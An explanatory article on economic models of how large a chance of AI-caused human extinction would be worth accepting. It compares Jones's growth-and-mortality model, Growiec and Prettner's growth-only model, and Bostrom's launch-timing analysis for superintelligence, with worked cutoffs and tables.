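# Life-extending and health benefits of AI in calculations of tolerable catastrophe risk

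## How a chance of extinction is weighed against a gain in welfare

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They compare two futures. In one, people never adopt the technology, and today's death rates and ordinary economic growth continue. In the other, people adopt it, and it either kills everyone or makes people better off. The result depends heavily on the kind of benefit assumed. The largest acceptable chance of extinction is often a few percent or less if AI only makes people richer, but it can rise above 25 percent if AI also lowers death rates. Illness and early death are far more common in some countries than in others, so the health benefits also affect who has most reason to want AI soon.

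Suppose an AI system would permanently halve everyone's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, but has some chance of killing every human being as soon as people start using it. Nobody can make it safer, and the only choice is to adopt it now or never. Most people would think a one-in-a-million chance of extinction worth accepting for this benefit and a 99 percent chance far too high, so there should be some chance in between at which the two options are equally good.

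The method for finding that figure comes from health economics. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones used it in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) to study how much a society should spend on living longer. Jones extended it to technologies that can save lives or take them in *Life and Growth* (2016), then applied it to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the case of people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

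### The risk cutoff

The figure in question is the *risk cutoff*, with the symbol δ* (delta star). It is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting the AI still leaves expected welfare no lower than not adopting it. If U stands for total welfare, the cutoff is the value of δ* that satisfies

U(without AI) = (1 − δ*) × U(with AI)

The right-hand side is expected welfare after adoption. People survive with probability 1 − δ* and enjoy U(with AI). They die with probability δ*, which adds nothing because death counts as zero. Rearranging gives δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI). Adoption has the higher expected welfare if the actual risk is below δ*. A draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) contains an early form of this comparison, in which a person decides whether to do research that will probably raise consumption but has a small chance of being fatal.

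Calculating the tradeoff requires a measure of U. Hall and Jones begin with people who face the same *mortality rate*, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, at every age. If that rate is constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m. When 1 percent of those still alive die each year, some people die at once and a few live for centuries, but life expectancy is 1/0.01 = 100 years. Real death rates climb steeply with age, and Hall and Jones call the assumption unrealistic and drop it in their full model. But it simplifies the arithmetic, because welfare over a lifetime is then life expectancy multiplied by the welfare of a single year.

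If AI cuts annual mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. If a year of life is equally good with or without AI, and counts the same however far off it is, the cutoff risk δ* is given by 100 = (1 − δ*) × 200, so it is 50 percent. Adopting AI gives an expected 180 years of life if the risk of extinction is 10 percent and 80 years if it is 60 percent, compared with 100 years without AI. How pleasant a year of life is doesn't affect the cutoff, because it multiplies both sides of the equation.

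That bet amounts to a coin flip in which heads doubles one's remaining life and tails means immediate death. Few people would take it, and Bostrom uses such a flip to show that most people do not value a long life in strict proportion to its length. Someone who refuses may care about more than the number of years people get, such as the survival of humanity, or may value each additional year less the more years they already have. Hall and Jones allow for this decline in a more general version of their model, where lifetime welfare can rise more slowly than life expectancy. If welfare rose with the square root of life expectancy, for example, doubling life expectancy would multiply welfare by only 1.41, and the cutoff in the example would fall from 50 to 29 percent.

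### Discounting the future

Later years may also count for less because of discounting, which reduces the value of future welfare by a constant percentage for each year of delay. People are reluctant to wait for good things partly because they might die first, but Bostrom leaves this out of the discount rate because the mortality rate already accounts for it. The discount rate therefore reflects only pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it happens later.

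The *effective discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which future welfare is marked down for reasons other than mortality. A year of life t years ahead has the weight e^(−(r + m)t), because the person may not live to see it and because it counts for less if they do. Over all future years, these weights sum to 1/(r + m), which replaces the life expectancy 1/m. The cutoff for the AI that halves death rates changes as follows.

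| Effective discount rate | Discounted years without AI | Discounted years with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1% | 50 | 66.7 | 25% |
| 3% | 25 | 28.6 | 12.5% |

The cutoff falls because most of the added years lie a century or more away, so discounting gives them very little weight. Extinction would also take away the coming decades, which keep most of their weight. *The A.I. Dilemma* starts with a discount rate of 1 percent, while Bostrom's medium rate is 3 percent. The cutoff differs by a factor of two between these rates, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which is right.

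### Comparing extra wealth with extra years

So far the calculation has assumed that AI changes only how long people live. If AI also makes people richer, a year with AI is better than a year without it, so the welfare of a year no longer cancels out of the equation. The calculation then has to compare extra consumption (what people buy and use) with extra years of life.

Economists generally assume that each additional dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The *curvature of utility*, γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* the welfare of one year at consumption c is

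u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where ū is a constant. With γ = 2 this becomes ū − 1/c. If consumption today equals 1, the first doubling adds 1/2 to the welfare of a year, the next adds 1/4 and the one after that 1/8, so that no amount of wealth can lift it above ū. There is such a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 1 a logarithm replaces the fraction. Every doubling then adds the same amount and there is no ceiling at all.

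In most of economics, adding a constant such as ū to every outcome changes nobody's choice, but Hall and Jones stress that ū matters for questions of life and death. Death counts as zero, so a larger ū raises the value of being alive compared with being dead, and of extra years compared with extra goods. Economists choose ū by looking at how much money people give up for safety.

The usual measure is the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total amount a population would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one expected life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life in that group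 is $10 million. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Jones also uses about $10 million, for an American aged 40 with perhaps 40 years to live. That is $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as yearly consumption per person. Official figures have since risen, and the current one in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. But the models use the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption, which has hardly changed. The department's 2023 value of $13.2 million is $330,000 a year over 40 years, about six times the $56,000 that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives for consumption per person in that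 year.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a ratio of six means that a year of life today has a welfare of 6 and that ū is 7. Unlimited wealth would raise the welfare of each year from 6 to 7, or by one-sixth. Before discounting, doubling the number of years would double total welfare. This is the basic reason longer lives can count for so much more than wealth in these calculations.

The dollar figures are a weak guide to extinction risk because they come from much smaller risks. EPA rules typically lower a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most, whereas a cutoff of 5 percent is a risk fifty times as large. Multiplying the value of a life by risks of that size soon gives implausible results. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, which Jones notes is already more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Avoiding a 25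 percent risk would be worth $2.5 million, far more than most people could ever pay. The models avoid this problem by using the dollar evidence only to fix ū. For larger risks or larger changes in income, the results then depend on the assumed shape of the utility function, which is one reason the choice of γ affects them so much.

### Whose lives count

U is the welfare of some group of people, and who belongs to that group is a moral question. On a *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist count. Extinction is then as bad as the early deaths of about eight billion people. On an *impersonal view*, the interests of people who may or may not come to exist also count, so the loss from extinction also includes every later generation that would have lived. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and leaves the impersonal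 one for later work.

Jones's 2025 paper on spending starts from a "selfish" calculation that covers only people now alive, to which a term for the welfare of future generations can be added. The planner in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* instead adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born.

The meaning of r depends on whether the calculation includes people not yet born. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, births add people to every future year, which partly offsets the planner's time preference, so r is time preference minus the birth rate. An r of 1 percent could mean a time preference of 2 percent and a birth rate of 1 percent. In a calculation that covers only existing people, r is time preference alone. Two authors who both set r at 1 percent may therefore disagree about how much the future matters.

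### What a cutoff leaves open

A risk cutoff depends on the size of AI's benefits and the value people place on them, not on the actual probability of extinction. A reader who accepts a cutoff of 25 percent can therefore still believe that the real risk is 1 percent or 60 percent. Evidence on the real risk has to come from elsewhere, such as a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

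Even when a risk is below the cutoff, reducing it before adopting the AI can be better than accepting it. If the AI in the example carries a 10 percent risk, far below the undiscounted cutoff of 50 percent, adopting it at once gives a life expectancy of 180 years. If five years of safety work would bring the risk down to 2 percent, waiting would raise life expectancy to about 191 years, even though about 5 percent of people would die of ordinary causes during the wait. Adopting the AI at once is much better than never adopting it, but waiting is better still. Jones accepts that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still fall, and applies the calculation to the point after which it cannot. Bostrom, who models the timing explicitly, says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

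The same methods can show how much it is worth spending to make AI safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a planner who decides how much extinction risk to tolerate for faster growth and how much to pay to avoid it. They find that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on safety research. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, without counting future generations. But in about a third of the simulations Jones described to Gilson (2026), the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money would have done little to reduce it.

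## How lower mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's growth model

*The A.I. Dilemma* contains two models. In the first, AI's only benefit is higher consumption. Each year of use makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, and Jones asks how long people should keep using it. A year of life is initially worth six times yearly consumption, so a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad as a 6 percent cut in consumption. The 10 percent gain is larger, so people should keep using AI at first. But as they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop once it is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

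How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility (γ). With log utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first. This takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent. At γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. At γ = 3, the total risk is only 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, which exceeds the 10 percent gain, so they should never start.

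This model does not include improvements in medicine. The second model adds them and replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at adoption.

### The welfare formula

In the second model, the planner's measure of total welfare is

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here ρ (rho) is pure time preference, N(t) is the population at time t, and u(c(t)) is the welfare from one person living for a year at consumption c(t). Consumption per person grows at a constant rate g. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m, so time preference and population growth combine into the weight e^(−(r + m)t), with r = ρ − b.

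With today's population and consumption both set to 1, and γ above 1, the integral comes to

U = ū / (r + m) − [1 / (γ − 1)] × 1 / (r + m + (γ − 1)g)

The first term is the welfare people would have if they lived at the ceiling ū from the start, as if they were infinitely rich. The second term is what they lose by being less rich than that. Faster growth shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. Lower mortality raises the first term, which is usually far larger. (It also raises the second a little, since people who live longer spend more years below the ceiling.)

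Adopting the AI changes g and m immediately and permanently. With probability δ it instead kills everyone at that same moment. The risk cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(g0, m0) / U(g1, m1)

where the subscript 0 marks the rates without AI and 1 the rates with it.

### Cutoffs with and without lower mortality

Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and mortality is 1 percent a year. The effective discount rate is 1 percent, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. AI raises growth either to 10 percent or to infinity, a "singularity" in which everyone becomes infinitely rich at once. Mortality either stays at 1 percent or falls to 0.5 percent. These are the resulting risk cutoffs.

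| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite growth, mortality unchanged | Infinite growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The γ = 2 row is easy to check by hand. The ceiling ū is 7, so the formula becomes U = 7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g).

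- Without AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With 10 percent growth and unchanged mortality, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.
- With 10 percent growth and halved mortality, U = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0 percent.

Fivefold faster growth adds less than 17 units of welfare to the original 325. Halving mortality as well adds another 116.

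Infinite growth does little better than 10 percent growth at γ = 2, because all it can do is remove the 25 units that people lose by living below the ceiling. Jones derives a formula for this case, in which AI brings infinite wealth and leaves mortality alone:

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)g0 / (r + m)]

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. At γ = 2 and v = 6, the first fraction is 1/7, the share of the ceiling that people today have yet to reach. The second is 1/2, because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually close much of that gap without any AI. Multiplying them gives 7.1 percent. At γ = 3 the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6 percent. In the SIEPR article Jones remarks that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity, since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

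Near log utility (γ = 1), acceptable risk has effectively no ceiling. At γ = 1 or below, a planner would take any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics concentrates on values of γ above 1.

### How much of the cutoff comes from mortality

Jones's table always pairs lower mortality with faster growth, so it has no entry for an AI that only improves health. The same formula covers that case if growth stays at 2 percent and mortality halves. At γ = 2, U is then 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/438.1, or 25.8 percent. An AI that only halved mortality would therefore justify almost as much risk as one that also raised growth to 10 percent.

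The next table repeats this for other values of γ. The middle column and the γ = 1.5 row are additions to Jones's results, calculated with the same formula.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 26.5% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

The growth column falls by a factor of 18 from top to bottom, while the mortality column hardly changes. The large cutoffs at γ = 2 and 3 therefore come almost entirely from the assumption about health. Growth matters more than mortality near log utility, but only until γ reaches about 1.1. If γ is well above 1, the acceptable risk depends much more on how much longer AI will let people live than on how rich it will make them.

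Jones (2025) explains the contrast in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Rich people have little use for a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, but they could use more years to enjoy what they already have.

### Why mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units"

The mortality column stays close to 25 percent for a reason that is easiest to see when consumption is constant. Total welfare is then proportional to the number of discounted years of life, 1/(r + m), so the cutoff is

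δ* = 1 − (r + m1) / (r + m0) = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0)

This is the *mortality-only cutoff*. With Jones's rates it equals 0.5/2, or 25 percent, the same as in the earlier example with a 1 percent discount rate. The figures in the table are slightly higher because they assume that consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Lower mortality mostly adds years in the distant future, when people are richer and each year is a little better.

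The formula can also be read as a comparison of two chances of dying. Without AI, a person can expect 1/(r + m0) = 50 discounted years of life. AI lowers the chance of dying in each of those years by half a percentage point, so in total it removes a 25 percent chance, after discounting, of dying from ordinary causes. In return, the planner will accept up to a 25 percent chance of dying in an extinction. The two probabilities can be compared directly because people lose the same thing in either case, the life they would otherwise have gone on to live in the world with AI.

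Jones says that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. In the lecture slides, Jones writes that "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", and that only the total risk matters. Jones also makes the point with the yearly extinction risk δ from the first model. If people also face a yearly mortality rate m, their chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends on δ and m only through their sum. An AI that cut mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year but added a permanent extinction risk of 0.5 percent a year would leave everybody's chance of reaching any given age unchanged.

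The mortality-only cutoff depends only on the two mortality rates and the effective discount rate. It doesn't include v, the value of a year of life, so the planner can use it without putting a dollar value on a life. Extra consumption can't be traded against death so directly. To compare a 10 percent raise with a 1 percent chance of dying, the planner first has to decide what the raise is worth, which requires values for ū and γ, neither of which appears in the mortality-only cutoff.

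### Smaller reductions in mortality

The mortality-only cutoff is proportional to the fall in mortality. A 10 percent cut, from 1 percent a year to 0.9 percent, gives a cutoff of 0.1/2, or 5 percent, a fifth of the cutoff for halving mortality. The 10 percent cut would still raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 111. The table below applies Jones's other assumptions to mortality cuts of different sizes. Only the two combined entries for a 50 percent cut, and those for no change, appear in Jones's results.

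| Fall in the mortality rate | Mortality-only cutoff | With 10% growth, γ = 2 | With 10% growth, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

At γ = 2, a 10 percent cut in mortality justifies about as much extinction risk as fivefold growth. To justify a 25 percent risk, AI has to cut mortality by about half. Jones acknowledges that this is a large change, and it needs its own evidence. If lower mortality is the only benefit counted, even eliminating ordinary death raises the maximum acceptable risk to only 50 percent, because a planner with a 1 percent discount rate gives little weight to the centuries of life people would gain.

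The formula compares mortality with AI to mortality without it, so m0 should include whatever progress medicine would make without AI. If mortality without AI were going to fall to 0.8 percent, an AI that brought it down to 0.5 percent would have a mortality-only cutoff of 0.3/1.8, or about 17 percent. Jones favors the health argument by holding mortality without AI at 1 percent forever, while letting consumption without AI keep growing by 2 percent a year.

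Less obviously, Jones also assumes that the birth rate stays fixed when mortality falls, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. For a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, lower mortality is beneficial only because more people are alive. If the birth rate also fell by half a point, r would rise from 1 to 1.5 percent as m fell from 1 to 0.5 percent. The sum r + m would stay at 2 percent, and the γ = 2 cutoff would drop from 29.0 back to 4.9 percent.

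Jones addresses the worry about permanently faster population growth with another example, in which the same number of people are born every year and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The example still assumes that longer lives do not lead to fewer births. A calculation that covers only people already alive does not need this assumption, so the mortality-only cutoff is better supported for existing people than for a planner who also counts people not yet born.

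Jones also finds that lower discount rates raise the cutoffs when AI reduces mortality and lower them when it does not.

### A model with growth and no health gains

Growiec and Prettner calculate much lower acceptable risks than Jones does. Their model, in the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, counts faster growth as a benefit of AI, but not longer lives. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent. Their table lists the highest acceptable one-time extinction risk as 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but their closing discussion has the correct figure.) Jones's formula gives 10.3 percent for growth alone at the same γ, about 37 times as much, even though the growth rate used is only a third as high.

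They also consider AI that kills everyone later instead of at once. Their planner would adopt an AI certain to cause extinction only if people had at least 196 years first. If the danger came after 50 years, from an AI whose goals people could no longer correct, the planner would tolerate a probability of about 1.2 percent. Both results follow closely from the 0.28 percent figure. At a 3 percent discount rate, a loss 196 years away has 0.28 percent of the weight of the same loss today, and a loss 50 years away has about 22 percent. A 1.2 percent chance of disaster in 50 years is therefore about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of an immediate one. If the risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, their planner never adopts the AI at this γ.

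The gap with Jones comes from how the two models value a year of life. Jones chooses ū so that a year is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people give up for safety. Growiec and Prettner use no such evidence. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed for survival and set the welfare of someone at that minimum to zero, the same as death:

u(c) = (c^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

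How good life is today then depends on how far people's consumption already exceeds the minimum. The paper describes starting consumption only as today's level, but its 0.28 percent result implies a level about 47,000 times the minimum. That figure also reproduces the paper's 45 percent cutoff for log utility at the same discount and growth rates, so the paper very probably used it.

At γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 2(√c − 1) years of consumption. With c at 47,000, that is about 432 years of consumption, or 72 times Jones's figure. Jones puts yearly consumption per American at $56,000, so a year of life would be worth about $24 million, whereas the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life implies about $330,000.

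The four cutoffs below show the effect of swapping this assumption between the two models. All are for γ = 1.5 with no change in mortality, and only the 0.28 percent cutoff is a published result.

| Growth and discount rates | Year of life worth 6 years of consumption | Year of life worth 432 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10.3% | 0.18% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 15.8% | 0.28% |

The difference in the value of a year of life explains more than the whole gap between the two models' acceptable risks. If both models used the same value, Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk would be higher than Jones's, because they assume faster growth with AI and discount the future more heavily. The gap grows with γ. At γ = 2, their method makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and an earlier version of their paper, which used that γ, put the acceptable risk at about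 one in 100,000. With log utility, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, close to Jones's six, and the acceptable risk is large in both models.

A starting level of 47,000 looks like an amount in dollars per person. If so, the minimum needed for survival would be one dollar a year, which is far too low. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, starting consumption would be 47 times the minimum, a year of life would be worth about 12 years of consumption, and the cutoff would rise from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent. The 0.28 percent cutoff is therefore weak evidence that growth cannot justify a risk of a few percent. Some caution would still be warranted after any reasonable correction, because with γ above 1 there is a limit to what wealth can add. Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their numbers because a single parameter describes both how people spread consumption over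 time and how much extinction risk they would accept. Jones's growth cutoffs have the same weakness.

Including health gains would raise their cutoff about as much as using a lower value of life. Suppose people in their model also died at 1 percent a year and AI halved that rate. With their 3 percent discount rate, the cutoff based on lower mortality alone would be 0.5/(3 + 1), or 12.5 percent, about 45 times the risk they accept for growth. This cutoff would be the same whether a year of life was worth 6 years of consumption or 432.

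Growiec and Prettner discuss an AI that lowers a death rate, and compare it to Jones's case, but the rate is humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war. They argue that this risk is too small for reducing it to matter much, since natural hazards alone would leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, and nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. The arithmetic supports this. If humanity could otherwise expect another 10,000 years, its background risk would be 0.01 percent a year, and removing it completely would justify an AI risk of only about 0.3 percent at their discount rate. In Jones's model, an individual's chance of dying in a given year is a hundred times higher than that background risk, which is why lower mortality can justify much more AI risk there.

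## Life expectancy of people alive today and the cost of waiting

Bostrom considers only the life expectancy of people already alive, so his answer does not depend on future birth rates, whereas the answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* does. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), nearly all of these people will die within a century. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The disease will be fatal without an operation, which could kill the patient at once or add many good years. He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette because a healthy person can decline to play.

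### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a one-time extinction risk δ, it raises life expectancy as long as

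(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

The risk cutoff is therefore 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33.3 percent.

The general formula also allows for better years. If q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life without and with superintelligence, then

δ* = 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Doubling the quality of life raises the 33 percent cutoff to 67 percent. It raises the 97 percent cutoff only to 98.6 percent, because that cutoff is already close to the maximum of 100 percent.

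When quality stays the same, the formula reduces to (m0 − m1)/m0, which is the mortality-only cutoff with an effective discount rate of zero. Bostrom's figure is much higher than Jones's 25 percent because Bostrom assumes mortality falls by 97 percent instead of half and does not discount distant years. The table below adds discounting. Only the 33.3 and 97.1 percent entries are Bostrom's, and the others follow from the mortality-only formula.

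| Life expectancy with superintelligence | No discounting | 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 23.8% | 15.2% |
| 80 years | 50.0% | 35.7% | 22.7% |
| 200 years | 80.0% | 57.1% | 36.4% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 69.4% | 44.2% |
| No deaths at all | 100% | 71.4% | 45.5% |

At Bostrom's medium rate of 3 percent, the cutoff falls from 97 to 44 percent. Extending life from 200 to 1,400 years then adds less than 8 percentage points, and abolishing death adds about one more.

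The discounted figures also depend on when people would otherwise die. The model uses a constant mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year, which puts many of the deaths in the near future. If people's remaining lifetimes were spread evenly from 0 to 80 years, the average would still be 40 years, but the 44 percent cutoff would fall to 36 percent.

If the risk of catastrophe is below the cutoff, launching raises the average life expectancy of people alive today. Bostrom does not claim that such a risk is acceptable all things considered, since that judgment would have to include other important factors. Critics think those factors matter too much to set aside. Haggstrom, for example, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis never mentions consent.

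### The best time to launch

A heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the extinction risk by a constant fraction each year, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p0 × e^(−r't). Here p0 is the risk of launching today and r' is the rate of safety progress. (If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r' is 0.105, because the model uses continuous rates.) Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m0. The expected remaining life of someone alive today is

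E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−r't)) / m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest at

t* = (1/r') × ln[p0 × (m0 + r') / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

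If safety improves by 10 percent a year, that expression equals 5.37 × p0. At a starting risk of 20 percent, it equals 1.07. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the expression equals 2.68 and the wait is 9.4 years.

Both waits end when the risk has fallen to the same level:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r') = 18.6 percent

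At that point, another year of research would lower the extinction risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay would also deprive about 2 percent of people of their chance at a very long life. If the risk starts higher, the wait should be longer, but it should end at the same level of risk.

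For example, a 60 percent risk is well below the 97 percent cutoff, but people would do better to wait about eleven years, until the risk falls to 19 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Same, with a 3% discount rate | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
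| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The waits in the last two columns are Bostrom's and do not include discounting. The launch risks come from the same formulas. When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves so little that people should accept a 50 percent risk immediately. When it improves very fast, they soon reach a low risk and have no reason to wait longer. The long waits come from high starting risks combined with slow progress. At 1 percent a year, for example, a starting risk of 80 percent calls for a wait of 14.3 years. (Bostrom's table also gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent, but the formula gives about 31.)

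In the model, the launch date sometimes makes little difference to life expectancy. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, launching today gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the optimal 8 months adds less than one year. With a 50 percent starting risk, however, the nine-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

### How many people die during the wait

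The constant mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In a population of eight billion, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of people. The rate is too high at first because most people alive today have a low chance of dying this year and a much higher one decades from now. This affects the timing of the launch, which depends on how many people die before it, but not the 97 percent cutoff, which depends only on average remaining life.

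Using 0.8 percent for m0 in the timing formula lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent, if safety still improves by 10 percent a year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years, and if it starts at 50 percent, from 9 years to about 19. The waits grow this much because, at a risk of 20 percent, a year of research removes 2 percentage points of extinction risk, while fewer than 1 percent of people die that year. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they get older.

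This correction is smaller in absolute terms when safety progress is faster. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year, the best wait is 4.3 years instead of 2.6. Bostrom's general finding that waits should be short is therefore most secure when safety research is very productive, and least secure at moderate rates of progress, where the model's recommendation depends most on mortality. An average also hides differences between people, since those who are old or sick have less time to wait.

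Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait for a much lower risk before launching superintelligence. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs the one-time danger of superintelligence against the continuing danger of extinction from other causes. The model does not count ordinary deaths during the wait, so humanity should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly background risk. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1 percent. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that humanity's chance of extinction replaces a person's chance of dying.

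### Discounting, better lives and caution about long gambles

Bostrom adds three complications to the timing model, one after another. The table shows their effect when safety improves by 10 percent a year and m0 is still 2.5 percent.

| What the model includes | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
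| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Same, and life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Same, and extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting both lengthens the wait and lowers the cutoff because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. With a discount rate r, the risk at which to launch becomes (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + r').

The better life would be after the launch, the less time people should wait, because they spend each year of delay living a worse life. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should launch at once only if the risk were below (m0 + r)/(m0 + r + r'), or 34 percent in this case. If the risk were higher, waiting for more safety research would improve their chance of reaching the better life.

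Impatience can also raise the tolerable launch risk if life improves enough. A 3 percent discount rate lowers that risk from 19 to 15 percent if quality of life stays the same, but raises it from 19 to 25 percent if quality doubles, because an impatient person wants the better years to start soon.

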